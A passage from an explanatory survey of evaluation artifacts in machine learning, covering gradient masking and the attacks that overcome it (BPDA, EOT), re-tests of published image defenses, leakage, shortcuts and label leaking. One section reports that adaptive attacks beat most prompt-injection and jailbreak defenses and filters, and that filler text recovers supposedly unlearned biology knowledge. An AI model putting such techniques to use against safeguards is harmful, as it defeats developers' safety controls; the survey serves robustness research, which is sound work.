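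Many defenses clean up the image before they classify it, for example with JPEG compression. If $g$ is the cleaning step, then $g(x)$ looks much like $x$, and the simplest stand-in for $g$ is a function that returns its input unchanged. In the notation used earlier for the model and its loss, the approximation at an image $\hat{x}$ is

$$\nabla_x\, \ell(m_\theta(g(x)), y)\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x\, \ell(m_\theta(x), y)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

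The attacker cleans the image, computes the ordinary gradient at the cleaned image, and uses it to change the original image. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack may need more steps, but it still finds adversarial examples.

An attacker should use the stand-in only on the backward pass, because using it on the forward pass too means attacking a different model from the one that will classify the image. When Athalye and colleagues used it on both passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against another defense, PixelDefend.

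BPDA easily defeats the digit classifier that rounds its output to 3 or 7. The attacker computes the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, so FGSM produces the same images as it did for the original model, and the error rate goes back to 99%.

### Stochastic gradients

Some defenses randomly change the input or the model every time they classify an image. One resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then randomly pads it with zeros to 331. An attacker can use the gradient from one random draw to find a change to the image that fools the model on that draw. The next draw puts the pixels in different places, so the same change may not fool the model again.

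The correction is to look for a change that works on average over the draws, a method called *Expectation over Transformation* (EOT). Let $t$ be a random transformation from the distribution $T$ that the defense uses. The attacker wants to raise the expected loss, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\ell(m_\theta(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x\, \ell(m_\theta(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x\, \ell(m_\theta(t_i(x)), y)$$

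At every step, the attacker draws $k$ new transformations and averages their gradients. For a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network, ten draws per step gave useful gradients. The attacker has to know the distribution the defense draws from, but not which values it will draw when it classifies the finished image.

The designers of random resizing tested it against an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns. They dismissed an attack on a much larger set as "computationally impossible". EOT doesn't need to go through all the patterns, because a fresh sample at each step is enough. Athalye and colleagues also object in general to limiting an attacker's computing power. If it takes ten seconds to fool one model and one second to fool another, they don't regard the first as more robust.

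Randomness also complicates the scoring, since the model may get an image right on one try and wrong on the next. Against random resizing, Athalye and colleagues counted their attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten, and it still succeeded on every image.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Other defenses clean an image by running it through a network many times, with each output becoming the next input. To get the gradient, the attacker must work back through every pass, and each one multiplies the gradient by some factor. If every pass halves it, 100 passes shrink it to about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ of its original size, and after about 150 the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. If every pass multiplies it by 1.5, 100 passes make it about $4 \times 10^{17}$ times larger, and errors from early in the calculation grow along with it.

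A change of variables can avoid the loop. Instead of searching over images $x$, the attacker searches over some other quantity $z$ and sets $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is a differentiable function that satisfies

$$g(h(z)) = h(z)$$

This means $h$ produces only images that the cleaning step $g$ does not change. The classifier gives the same answer for those images with or without $g$, so the attacker can leave $g$ out and take the gradient through $h$.

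Defense-GAN uses an image generator trained on handwritten digits to replace each input with a similar image that the generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect version of the defense would have left these unchanged, and its accuracy would have been 0%. The actual defense finds each replacement by an imperfect search, which changed the images enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images.

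### Nine defenses from one conference

To find out how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks circumvented six of them completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially, while staying within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

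| Defense | How it works | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy on re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of 0s and 1s | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Also trains the model on adversarial examples | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Alters the image, for example by rebuilding it from patches of clean images | over 60% | 0% |
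| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Uses a generative model to move the image towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples made for an earlier model | 16% | 15% |

The rows aren't comparable because the papers used different image datasets and different limits on the attacker. Of the remaining defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients, the one that randomly switches off parts of the network fell to 0% accuracy. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. A method for detecting adversarial examples, which its designers had not proposed as a defense, kept 5% accuracy, and Defense-GAN kept 55%.

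Some of the original tests were careful. Ordinary PGD wouldn't work on thermometer encoding, so its original evaluation used a special attack built for rows of digits. That attack left the basic version at 50% accuracy, while BPDA took it to 0%. The original attack was much too weak even though it was adapted to the defense, as later guidelines would advise.

The two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were forms of *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it the correct answers for the resulting images. Cascade adversarial training was reported to be only slightly robust, and Athalye and colleagues found it almost as robust as reported. The better-known version, by Mądry and colleagues, trains on images made with PGD. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 47% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories,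 with $\epsilon$ at about 8 on the 0–255 scale, but they couldn't get it below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed.

Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 30% accuracy under attack, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the designers training the model on examples from their own weak attack, so that it had not learned to withstand a stronger one. Training against a weak attack can therefore produce a less robust model, and evaluating with the same attack can make that model look better than the alternative.

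The 47% is still only an upper limit, since a stronger attack might fool the model on more images.

### Masking that nobody intended

Gradients can also disappear in a model that has no defense. Some US voting machines scan paper ballots and decide whether each bubble is marked or blank. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked whether someone who controls the printing could make a machine learning classifier read blank bubbles as marked, using changes too slight for voters to notice. They trained six ordinary classifiers on bubble images and found that standard attacks on some of them failed even when the attacker could change the image completely.

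They traced the failure to the last step of the calculation. A classifier of this kind computes a score $z_i$ for each answer, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Its gradient with respect to the scores is $p - y$, where $y$ has a 1 for the correct answer and a 0 for the other.

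For one marked bubble, the scores were 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". The exact probability of "blank" is about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, which is below the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can store at full precision (about $10^{-38}$), and the calculation returned zero. The probabilities were then exactly 1 and 0, the same as $y$, so the gradient at the last layer, $p - y$, was zero, and so was the gradient at every earlier layer back to the pixels. For a similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1, the probability of "blank" was about $10^{-16}$, which isn't zero, so PGD can still use the sign of the gradient.

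Mahmood and colleagues fixed this by changing the loss so that the attack directly reduced the difference between the two scores, without softmax. In the example above, that difference is 97.8, which a computer can handle easily.

The effect was largest for a ResNet-20, a common type of image network, trained on clearly marked and clearly blank bubbles. With no limit on how much each pixel could change, the network kept 100% accuracy when the attack used the standard loss but fell to 0% when it used the new one. The 100% can't be right, since an attacker with no limit can turn a blank bubble into a filled one.

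The same network was hard to fool with small changes to the input, though. When $\epsilon$ was 16 on the 0–255 scale, it kept 99.5% accuracy even under the new loss. A second ResNet-20, whose training data also included ambiguous marks, kept 64.7% under the standard loss at that $\epsilon$ and 0% under the new one. An attack that gets a zero gradient hasn't searched properly, so its failure doesn't show whether a proper search would have fooled the network.

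Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to observe masking in classifiers without a defense, but *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* is at least a near precedent. It studied models trained with a method that limits how much any one example can influence the model and adds random noise. The noise is meant to protect people's data, not to stop adversarial examples. In one small network for handwritten digits, with a lot of noise and a loose limit on each example's influence, PGD stopped improving after about ten steps and never fooled the model on every image. Earlier researchers had seen a similar plateau and concluded that private training could make models more robust. A second network showed no plateau with the same settings, so the effect depends on the network as well as the training method.

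Masking can depend on chance. TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary images against stable answers on altered ones. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that this training sometimes produces a model that looks much more robust under PGD than under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. A researcher who finds no masking in one TRADES model therefore can't assume that the next one will be free of it.

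### When the software computes the wrong gradient

Diffusion-based purification combines most of these difficulties. A diffusion model is trained to generate images from random noise by removing the noise a little at a time. The defense adds noise to an incoming image to try to drown out any adversarial change, uses the diffusion model to clean the image, and passes the result to a classifier. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's poor performance against this defense to the randomness of the process, its many steps, and the large amount of memory needed to compute gradients back through all the steps.

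Researchers saved memory by approximating the gradient. The designers of DiffPure, an early purification defense, used the adjoint method. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this choice because the method's accuracy depends on its numerical solver. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, and averaged over the randomness with EOT. DiffPure and a similar defense, GDMP, both did worse than their designers had claimed.

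In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) then found mistakes in the code meant to compute exact gradients. In some of it, rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Some code also ignored part of the route by which the input affects the result. When they corrected only the gradients and kept the previous scoring method, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62.11% to 48.05%, and GDMP's fell from 24.53% to 19.53%.

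The most extreme case is MimicDiffusion, which builds a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the process. The steering signal is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to compute the gradient of a gradient, which standard software doesn't do by default. The original evaluation reported 92.67% robust accuracy using an attack that had no meaningful gradient to follow, while Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73%.

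Part of that fall comes from stricter scoring. Kassis and colleagues purified each image 128 times and counted it as a failure if the classifier got any copy wrong. The ten-out-of-ten rule that Athalye and colleagues tried was much more lenient on the defense. When Kassis and colleagues took a majority vote over the copies instead, MimicDiffusion scored 25.78%, so most of the drop remains without the stricter rule.

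Whether this counts as gradient masking is debatable. Kassis and colleagues blame the inflated scores on faulty gradient code and faulty scoring, and say that the defense's true gradients work quite well for finding adversarial examples. By the definition used here, such a model isn't masked. But Athalye and colleagues' category of shattered gradients includes incorrect gradients caused by numerical problems, and the inflated score looks the same either way. The distinction matters most to anyone fixing the test, because a masked model requires a different attack, while faulty code only needs to be corrected.

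Researchers also disagree about whether attacks should handle randomness by averaging. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all the random paths can mislead the attack, so they target the paths where the defense is vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues reran this attack with corrected gradients and compared it with ordinary averaging. Under majority vote, it lowered accuracy on DiffPure by about one point more than averaging did (three images out of 256), but it did clearly worse on GDMP, leaving 25.39% accuracy against 16.8%. When a single wrong copy counted as a failure, it did better on DiffPure, leaving 10.16% against 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues attribute that to chance, which may be too hasty for a seven-point gap. Their results favour averaging overall, but Wang and colleagues could still be right about some defenses.

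### Weak searches in language models

The same overstatement occurs in tests that make little or no use of gradients. Developers of language models try to prevent *jailbreaks*, in which a user gets the model to do something its developer has forbidden, and *prompt injections*, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. Researchers who propose a defense often test it on a fixed list of attack texts from earlier work. Others run a general-purpose attack with a small computing budget and don't adapt it to the defense.

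Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks and much more computing power. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new success rates were above 90% for most of the defenses. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against two defenses that add instructions or markers to the prompt, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The lowest rate that Nasr and colleagues report for any text filter was 71%, for PIGuard.

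These rates measure how often a determined attacker can eventually succeed on a test scenario, not what share of everyday attacks would get through. In some tests, the attacker could also see how confident a filter was in its decision. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. The models that grade such attacks make mistakes, which can make success rates too high or too low, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

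Even the improved automated attacks missed weaknesses that people found. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of scenarios and defenses, the researchers' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

These searches were weak, but gradient masking wasn't the cause, because trying a fixed list of attack texts doesn't use a gradient. Gradient-based attacks on language models exist, but Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable in general, because text comes in discrete units and a small change of wording can have large and unpredictable effects. BPDA, EOT and a change of variables all repair a gradient, so they wouldn't help an attacker who only tries texts from an old list. As with the ICLR defenses, the defenses in these tests looked strong because the search failed.

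Tests of *unlearning* can go wrong in a similar way. Unlearning methods are supposed to remove particular knowledge, such as copyrighted text or dangerous biology, from a trained model and leave the rest intact. The usual evidence that they worked is that the model does badly on questions about that subject. But the model may still have the knowledge and fail because the questions no longer bring it out.

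*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. The original model scored 66.5%. After a method called ELM, it scored about 30%, which looks like nearly complete removal. The researchers then reworded the questions in various ways. Putting irrelevant filler text in front of them raised the score to 57.3%, which recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that ELM had apparently removed. With the filler text, probes (small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity) could also identify the correct answer, so the knowledge was still in the model.

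The other methods withstood the tests. Rewording made little difference to models treated with RMU or TAR, and the probes found nothing useful after RMU. However, models treated with TAR and three other methods also did worse on general questions, so they may have resisted the prompts partly because they had become less capable overall.

As with adversarial training, surviving these searches is weaker evidence than failing one. Jang and colleagues did not try to retrain the models or alter their internals, and they cite other researchers who have recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge by editing a model or training it further on unrelated material.

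## Where each artifact enters the measurement

Researchers evaluate a model by averaging its results over a set of test items and assuming that the average would be about the same for the cases they care about. In a robustness test, they also attack each item before scoring it. Leakage, shortcuts and gradient masking interfere with this procedure at different points.

Suppose $n$ test items come from a source with distribution $D$, and the claim is about cases from a distribution $P$. An ordinary test relies on two approximations:

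$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(m_\theta(x_i), y_i)\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(m_\theta(x), y)\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(m_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

The left quantity is the average loss on the test set, the middle one is the expected loss on all the data the source could supply, and the right one is the expected loss in use.

The first approximation requires the test items to be independent of the training data. Leakage usually breaks this independence. If the training set contained a copy of a test item, the parameters $\theta$ depend on that item, and the model will tend to do better on it than on a new item from $D$. (An illegitimate feature, such as the record of blood pressure drugs, is an exception. Every item from $D$ has it and new patients don't, so it breaks the second approximation instead.)

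With a shortcut, the first approximation still holds, because the score is a fair estimate of how the model does on $D$. But in $D$ the cue and the intended ability lead to the same answers so often that the score doesn't show whether the model has the ability or uses the cue. The second approximation fails because the cue is less reliable in $P$.

With gradient masking, the search stops before finding the worst permitted change to each test item, even when the items are sound and represent the right population.

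A robustness test starts from ordinary test items, so leakage and shortcuts can distort it too. For example, a model that trained on the test images may resist attacks on them better than attacks on new images. Gradient masking interferes with attacks, so it can't raise an ordinary accuracy score, which is measured without one.

### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues give a formula for how far a search stops short. An attack $f$ takes a model, an input and its correct label, and returns a changed input within the permitted limit. The risk that researchers measure with this attack is

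$$\hat{R}_{\text{adv}}(\theta, f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(m_\theta(f(\theta,x,y)), y)\big]$$

and obscurity is the true adversarial risk minus this measured risk:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \hat{R}_{\text{adv}}(\theta, f)$$

Obscurity depends on both the model and the attack, so one model can have high obscurity to FGSM and almost none to PGD. It is never negative, because the true maximum is taken over all allowed inputs, including the one the attack finds. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, obscurity is the amount by which the reported robust accuracy is too high.

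This is why Uesato and colleagues contrast the attack-based estimate of loss, which is biased downwards, with the ordinary test loss, which is unbiased. Errors in the ordinary test loss cancel out over many test sets, but an attack's errors don't, because they all lower the estimate. A small test set can still be unusually hard to defend by chance, but the reported robust accuracy can't be too low for the items in it.

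It is now standard to read reported robust accuracy as an upper bound. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes it as a bound that a stronger attack makes tighter. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), this holds even for accuracy measured with AutoAttack, because someone may discover a more powerful attack.

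Researchers can't usually compute obscurity, since they would need to know the true risk. But if a second attack does better than the first, the difference between them is a minimum for the first attack's obscurity. Uesato and colleagues used this to examine PixelDefend, which cleans images with the help of a generative model. Its designers had found a gradient-based attack on the whole system impractical, because the gradients vanish on the way back through the long cleaning process. Their strongest attack instead ran FGSM on the undefended classifier and gave the resulting images to the defended one. Uesato and colleagues repeated this attack on CIFAR-10 photographs, with $\epsilon$ at 8 on the 0–255 scale, and PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy. (They used a modified version of the defense and their own test conditions, so this figure isn't comparable with the 46% from the original tests.)

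They then used an attack called SPSA, which needs only the model's outputs. It moves every pixel up or down at random by a small amount $c$, makes the opposite move, and compares the two losses:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\ell(m_\theta(x + c v), y) - \ell(m_\theta(x - c v), y)}{2c}\, v$$

Here $v$ is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel. The average of many such estimates points roughly in the direction that increases the loss, so the attack can proceed in steps as PGD does. SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to under 10%, so the defense's obscurity to the original attack was at least 65 percentage points. It may be higher, because each SPSA query requires PixelDefend to clean another image, and a longer search using more computation might fool the model on more images.

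A defense can have high obscurity even when its gradients are usable. The high-level guided denoiser, a network that tries to remove adversarial changes, won a competition against more than 100 attacks that were not designed for it. The designers' own "white-box" test also used images made to fool the undefended classifier, so it didn't use the denoiser's gradients. Uesato and colleagues measured 75% accuracy against such images on ImageNet. Because the denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, they then ran PGD on the denoiser and the classifier together, and accuracy fell to 0%.

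An adversarially trained model, by contrast, had 47% accuracy against PGD and 51% against SPSA, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues call this evidence "far from conclusive", but it is what one would expect if PGD had found nearly all the adversarial examples.

A fall in robust accuracy measures obscurity only if the attacker's powers stay the same. The originally reported robust accuracy of DiffPure, a diffusion-based defense, was 70.64% on CIFAR-10. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), later researchers measured 16.8% after they controlled the defense's randomness. An attacker who faces fixed randomness has an easier task than one who faces new random draws every time. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) accepts that a defense may keep fresh random draws secret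 as long as the attacker knows their distribution. By that standard, some of the drop in DiffPure's accuracy may come from a more powerful attacker instead of a better search.

Whether a robustness figure is too high or too low also depends on which attackers the claim covers. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that robustness measured with strong white-box attacks is higher than worst-case robustness but is a conservative estimate for attackers who know less. This seems right for most models. But if a model's gradients are masked, a gradient-based attack with full access can succeed less often than a black-box attack, and the figure then overstates robustness to black-box attackers too.

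The error runs in one direction only if researchers can reliably tell when an attack has succeeded. With an image classifier, they compare the answer with the label. With a language model, they often use another model to judge whether the output is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) criticizes the common practice of counting an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of many outputs. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless outputs 87% of the time. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms. The defense in such a test may be more robust than its score suggests.

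### One score, three errors

Consider three hypothetical evaluations, each with 1,000 items and a score of 76%.

In the evaluation with leakage, 200 items are duplicates of training items, and the model gets all of them right. It also gets 560 of the other 800 right, which is 70%.

In the evaluation with a shortcut, 600 items contain a cue that reveals the answer, and the model uses it to get all of them right. It gets 160 of the other 400 (40%) right.

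In the evaluation with masking, the model is vulnerable on 800 of the 1,000 items, meaning that some permitted change would make it answer wrongly. The attack finds such a change for only 240 of them, so the researchers count 760 items as robust and report a robust accuracy of 76%, when the true figure is 20%.

| | Leakage | Shortcut | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 76% | 76% | 76% |
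| After removing duplicates | 70% | 76% | 76% |
| On fresh items from the same source | 70% | 76% | 76% |
| After removing the cue | 76% | 40% | 76% |
| After strengthening the attack | no attack to strengthen | no attack to strengthen | falls towards 20% |
| True value | 70% | 40% | 20% |

The table assumes that each evaluation has only one fault, that the duplicates and the items with a cue are otherwise as hard as the rest, and that chance plays no part. But on 1,000 items, chance typically moves a score of around 70% by about 1.4 points, so a drop from 76% to 70% would be noticeable. On 100 items, chance would move it by about 4.6 points, so the researchers could easily miss the leakage.

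As with the pneumonia network, testing on fresh items doesn't reveal the shortcut, because 60% of them also contain the cue. It doesn't reveal masking either, because the model is just as vulnerable on those items and the attack is just as likely to miss the vulnerability. A researcher who got about 76% on every new test set might take the agreement as confirmation of the result.

It is also easier to tell when all duplicates have been removed than when an attack needs no more strengthening. If a better attack found 500 of the 800 vulnerable items, robust accuracy would drop from 76% to 50%. The new figure would still be 30 points above the true value of 20%, though the size of the drop could make the correction look complete. The original attack missed 56 points of risk (a true risk of 80% minus a measured risk of 24%), and the better attack would reveal only 26 of them.

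### Claims about success and claims about failure

High test accuracy supports the claim that a model can do something, while high robust accuracy supports the claim that no permitted attack succeeds on most of the test items. Carlini and colleagues therefore call robustness a "negative goal".

Leakage and shortcuts are rival explanations for the successes used to show that a model can do something. When the claim is that no attack succeeds, the evidence is a series of failed attacks, and the rival explanation is that the attacks were weak. A skeptic would therefore ask what else the attacker could have tried. Uesato and colleagues suggest a similar question for test designers: if the model did have adversarial examples, would this evaluation find them?

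Carlini and colleagues write that averaging over a few hundred or a few thousand sampled cases is often enough to estimate average performance. Sampling can't establish worst-case performance, however. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system would almost always look the same as one that never fails. An attacker who searches deliberately might find the failure quickly.

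One more error hardly affects a claim of 76% accuracy, since the model is expected to be wrong about a quarter of the time. But a single successful attack shows that a model is not robust on that image, provided the attack stays within the defense's stated limits. If a defense is claimed to resist only changes below a certain size, Carlini and colleagues don't count a larger change as breaking it, although they consider such results useful. Without stated limits, a robustness claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker who may change an image in any way can replace it with a different one.

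The difference is less sharp in practice, because robust accuracy is still an average over images. It needs a sound sample, and a larger sample makes it more precise. The search for each image's worst case is the only part that better sampling can't improve.

### Ten pitfalls in security research

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) grouped common errors by the stage of research where they occur. They then looked for these errors in 30 papers on subjects such as malware and network intrusion detection, drawn from the four leading security conferences.

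| Stage | Pitfall | Share of papers in which it was fully present |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling data | Sampling bias | 60% |
| | Inaccurate labels | 10% |
| Designing and training the system | Data snooping | 57% |
| | Spurious correlations | 20% |
| | Parameters chosen on test data | 10% |
| Evaluating performance | Inappropriate baselines | 20% |
| | Inappropriate measures | 33% |
| | Base rate fallacy | 10% |
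| Deployment | Evaluation only in the laboratory | 47% |
| | Inappropriate threat model | 17% |

Every paper had at least three of these pitfalls. Including papers where a pitfall was only partly present, sampling bias affected 90% and data snooping 73%. The reviewers gave the papers the benefit of the doubt, so the true shares may be higher. They also had trouble recognizing spurious correlations in papers that didn't try to explain their models' decisions, which makes the 20% figure especially uncertain.

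Leakage corresponds to what Arp and colleagues call data snooping, which is training with data that is typically not available in practice. Choosing parameters on the test data is a special case that they list separately because it can easily inflate results. Shortcuts fall under their category of spurious correlations and often result from sampling bias. Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy counts sampling bias as leakage, while Arp and colleagues treat it as a flaw in the data, separate from the spurious correlations a model learns from it.

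Arp and colleagues' experiment on Android malware shows how the two are connected. In large app collections, the harmless apps come mostly from Google Play and the malicious ones largely from Chinese app stores. When they trained and tested an established detector on such a mixture, it caught 96.4% of the malware, compared with 84.6% when all the apps came from Google Play. In the mixed data, the web address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs that an app was harmless, so the detector had partly learned to recognize the store. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten out of eleven apps were harmless and the detector still classified most of those correctly. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might have missed the problem.

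Another of their experiments complicates the "remove the cue" row in the table of hypothetical scores. Some programs try to identify who wrote a piece of code from its style. Researchers had tested them on entries to a programming contest, where many contestants paste the same personal template into every entry, including code that they never use. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), a shorter version of the paper, reports that deleting the unused code from the test entries lowered the accuracy of two such programs by 48%. Deleting it from the training entries as well and retraining the programs left accuracy only 6% to 7% lower than at the start. Removing a cue from the test alone therefore shows how much a particular model relied on it, but researchers have to retrain without the cue to find out how well the method can do with other features.

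None of the ten pitfalls covers an attack that is too weak. The closest is an inappropriate threat model, which covers papers that ignore attacks on the machine learning system itself. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an attacker who adapts to the system, which would help against gradient masking. But researchers can state a threat model correctly and still run an attack that fails to find the adversarial examples. The evaluation of thermometer encoding in the ICLR 2018 case study, which used a white-box attack built for that defense, is an example.

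Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, similarly reviewed 72 papers on language models and security. They found data leakage fully present in 20.8% of the papers and likely in another 37.5%, and spurious correlations present in 5.6% and likely in another 23.6%. The share of papers with leakage fully present is lower than in the earlier review, but this isn't good evidence that research has improved. Developers of language models often don't disclose their training data, so reviewers could frequently rate leakage only as "likely", for instance when a test set had been online before a model's training cutoff.

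Evertz and colleagues also measured the effect of leakage on language models that look for security flaws in code. Leaking 20% of the test data into the training data raised the F1 score, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that are correct, by about 0.08 to 0.11. The gain was almost proportional to the amount leaked, as the simple formula for memorized answers, $q(1-a)$, predicts for accuracy.

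Their nine pitfalls also leave out weak attacks, although about half of the papers concern the security or safety of the language models themselves. They do warn that poorly chosen prompts can miss a model's failures and overstate its safety. This is effectively a weak search, but they treat it as a matter of wording prompts to suit each model.

### Internal and external validity

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) draws on 107 surveys of evaluation problems across machine learning and sorts the problems into two groups. It distinguishes a *learning problem*, which is a particular dataset and scoring method, from a *task*, such as recognizing animals in photographs. A failure of *internal validity* makes a result wrong even for the learning problem. A failure of *external validity* means that a correct result on the learning problem doesn't carry over to the task or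 to other datasets.

Liao and colleagues classify leakage as an internal failure. They cite a study of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, which found that 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set. After researchers removed the duplicates, models' performance fell by as much as 14% in relative terms. Reusing a test set is also an internal failure, because researchers who keep choosing the models that score best on it gradually fit their choices to it. Researchers can't tell how large this effect is just from knowing that it can happen, and Liao and colleagues report that even a decade of reuse caused little or no such overfitting on popular benchmarks, including ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

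Shortcuts are an external failure. Liao and colleagues describe, for example, a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the positive training images showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had learned to detect the drain. Without those images, its performance fell by more than 20% on the cases that mattered most to doctors.

This division matches the two approximations for ordinary testing, but it separates similar cases. A chest drain is a treatment, like the drugs in the blood pressure study, and neither would help diagnose a new patient. Liao and colleagues would presumably count the drug record as leakage and an internal failure, because it directly reveals the answer, but they count the drain as a shortcut and an external failure. The main difference is that the drug record has its own column in a table, while the drain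 is part of an image.

Liao and colleagues have no category for weak attacks either. They mention adversarial robustness only as a field in which a well-tuned older method matched newer ones. Their nearest category is a proxy metric, which researchers use because the ideal measurement is too expensive, as when an automatic score replaces human judges of machine translation. An attack is a proxy for a maximum that nobody can compute. An automatic translation score can be too low or too high, but an attack on an image classifier can only overstate the model's robustness.

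Gradient masking can be an internal or an external failure, depending on the metric. If the metric is accuracy against PGD with 20 steps, a masked model's score is correct, and the mistake is treating it as evidence about other attacks, which is a failure of external validity. If the metric is accuracy under the worst permitted change, the score is wrong for the images in the test, so the failure is internal. Papers that propose defenses usually claim robustness to any change within a limit, so the internal reading fits them better. Faulty gradient code, as in some tests of diffusion-based defenses, is an internal failure under either metric, because the researchers didn't run the attack they reported.

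## Single-step adversarial training, where all three artifacts have been diagnosed

Adversarial training with PGD survived re-testing by Athalye and colleagues, but it is slow, because each training step requires a many-step attack on every image in the batch. Training against a one-step attack such as FGSM takes far less computation. Models trained this way often do very well against the attack they trained on and then fail almost completely against PGD. Researchers have blamed their false scores on leakage, on gradient masking and on a shortcut, roughly in that order. (Values of $\epsilon$ below are on the 0–255 scale.)

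### A score higher than clean accuracy

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a standard image network, on ImageNet and replaced half the images in each training batch with attacked versions. One model, trained and tested with FGSM, correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered test images (its *clean accuracy*) and between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM-altered images, depending on $\epsilon$.

These can't be true robust accuracies, because an attacker could hold the model to 76.6% by leaving every image unchanged. With $\epsilon$ at 8, FGSM lowered the error rate from 23.4% to 11.3%, so it must have corrected at least half of the model's mistakes.

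FGSM needs an image's true label to compute its gradient. Kurakin and colleagues believe that a one-step attack changes images so simply and predictably that the model can learn to recognize the change. Since the change depends on the label, recognizing it reveals the label. They call this *label leaking*. By their definition, an image's label has leaked if the model correctly classifies the version attacked with the true label but misclassifies the version attacked without it. This is data leakage at test time, since a real attacker has no reason to encode the true label in an image.

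Label leaking can also occur without producing a suspicious score. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an earlier classifier of handwritten digits and found that FGSM leaked up to 79 labels in a test set of 10,000 images. Nobody had noticed, because the attack caused many more errors than it prevented, so accuracy still fell.

Their remedy is to keep the true label out of the attack. A tester can use the model's top answer instead, or push the image towards the category the model rates least likely. When they trained and tested a model with the least-likely version, it had 77.3% accuracy on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% under attack, so accuracy was no longer higher under attack than on clean images.

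### What remained after the leak

Removing the leak did not make the models robust. The table compares an undefended model with one trained on the label-free attack, at $\epsilon = 16$. Both had clean accuracy of about 78%.

| Attack | Undefended model | Model trained on the one-step, least-likely attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely category | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely category | 0.7% | 1.5% |
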